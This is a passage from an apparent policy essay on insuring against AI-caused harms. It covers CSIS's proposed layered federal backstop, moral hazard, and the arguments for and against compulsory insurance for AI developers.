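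CSIS proposes a similar structure for AI. In a design it cites, private insurance pays about the first $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions pays next, and federal money is available only after both run out. CSIS prefers this to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, because there is evidence that the act has worked as a subsidy and weakened caution. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the federal backstop now but wait for better loss data before starting it.

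Nuclear power is a much easier case than AI, as CSIS recognizes. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. For AI, Congress would have to define in advance which failures count and who certifies them. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, Merck and its insurers had a $1.4 billion dispute over a war exclusion, which they settled only in January 2024.

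The chemical company probably wouldn't qualify for this backstop, because the proposal covers failures of widely used AI models, and a conventional optimizer isn't one. If it did qualify, the federal layer would help the company's victims but give the company no reason to turn the optimizer down. Trout suggests the government could charge a risk-based premium for covering disasters that private insurers can't. That could reward caution, though officials would have to estimate the risk themselves.

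A company that expects a government bailout can take more risk even if the government never has to pay. CSIS overlooks this when it says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers cope, because it would never pay out. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also questions why taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines.

### The case against compulsory cover

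New companies would find compulsory insurance hardest to afford. A startup might expect its plant to earn $5 million a year and still be unable to pay a $2.5 million premium before it has sold anything. This objection has political force. In 2003, two years after Texas tightened its rules for drillers, legislators considered repealing parts of the law, and supporters of the bill said it would protect small businesses (Texas House Research Organization, 2003). Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. Weil's argument is persuasive if the premium is close to the expected harm, but much less so if most of the premium is a charge for uncertainty.

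Insurers might also use their new importance to lobby for weaker liability, which would cut their claims without making anyone safer. Trout replies that victims' lawyers lobby too and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. A study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s also found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. But the single AI insurer that Trout favors would have a monopoly on compulsory cover, which those insurers didn't have.

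Governments might also leave safety to insurers and never develop the expertise to regulate AI themselves. Trout accepts that this could happen but notes that private and public rules can support each other. For example, insurers backed airbags and then lobbied the government to require them. Public regulation also has an advantage when a company has little to lose, because an inspector can shut down a dangerous plant before anyone gets hurt. But Shavell points out that the rules can only be as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.
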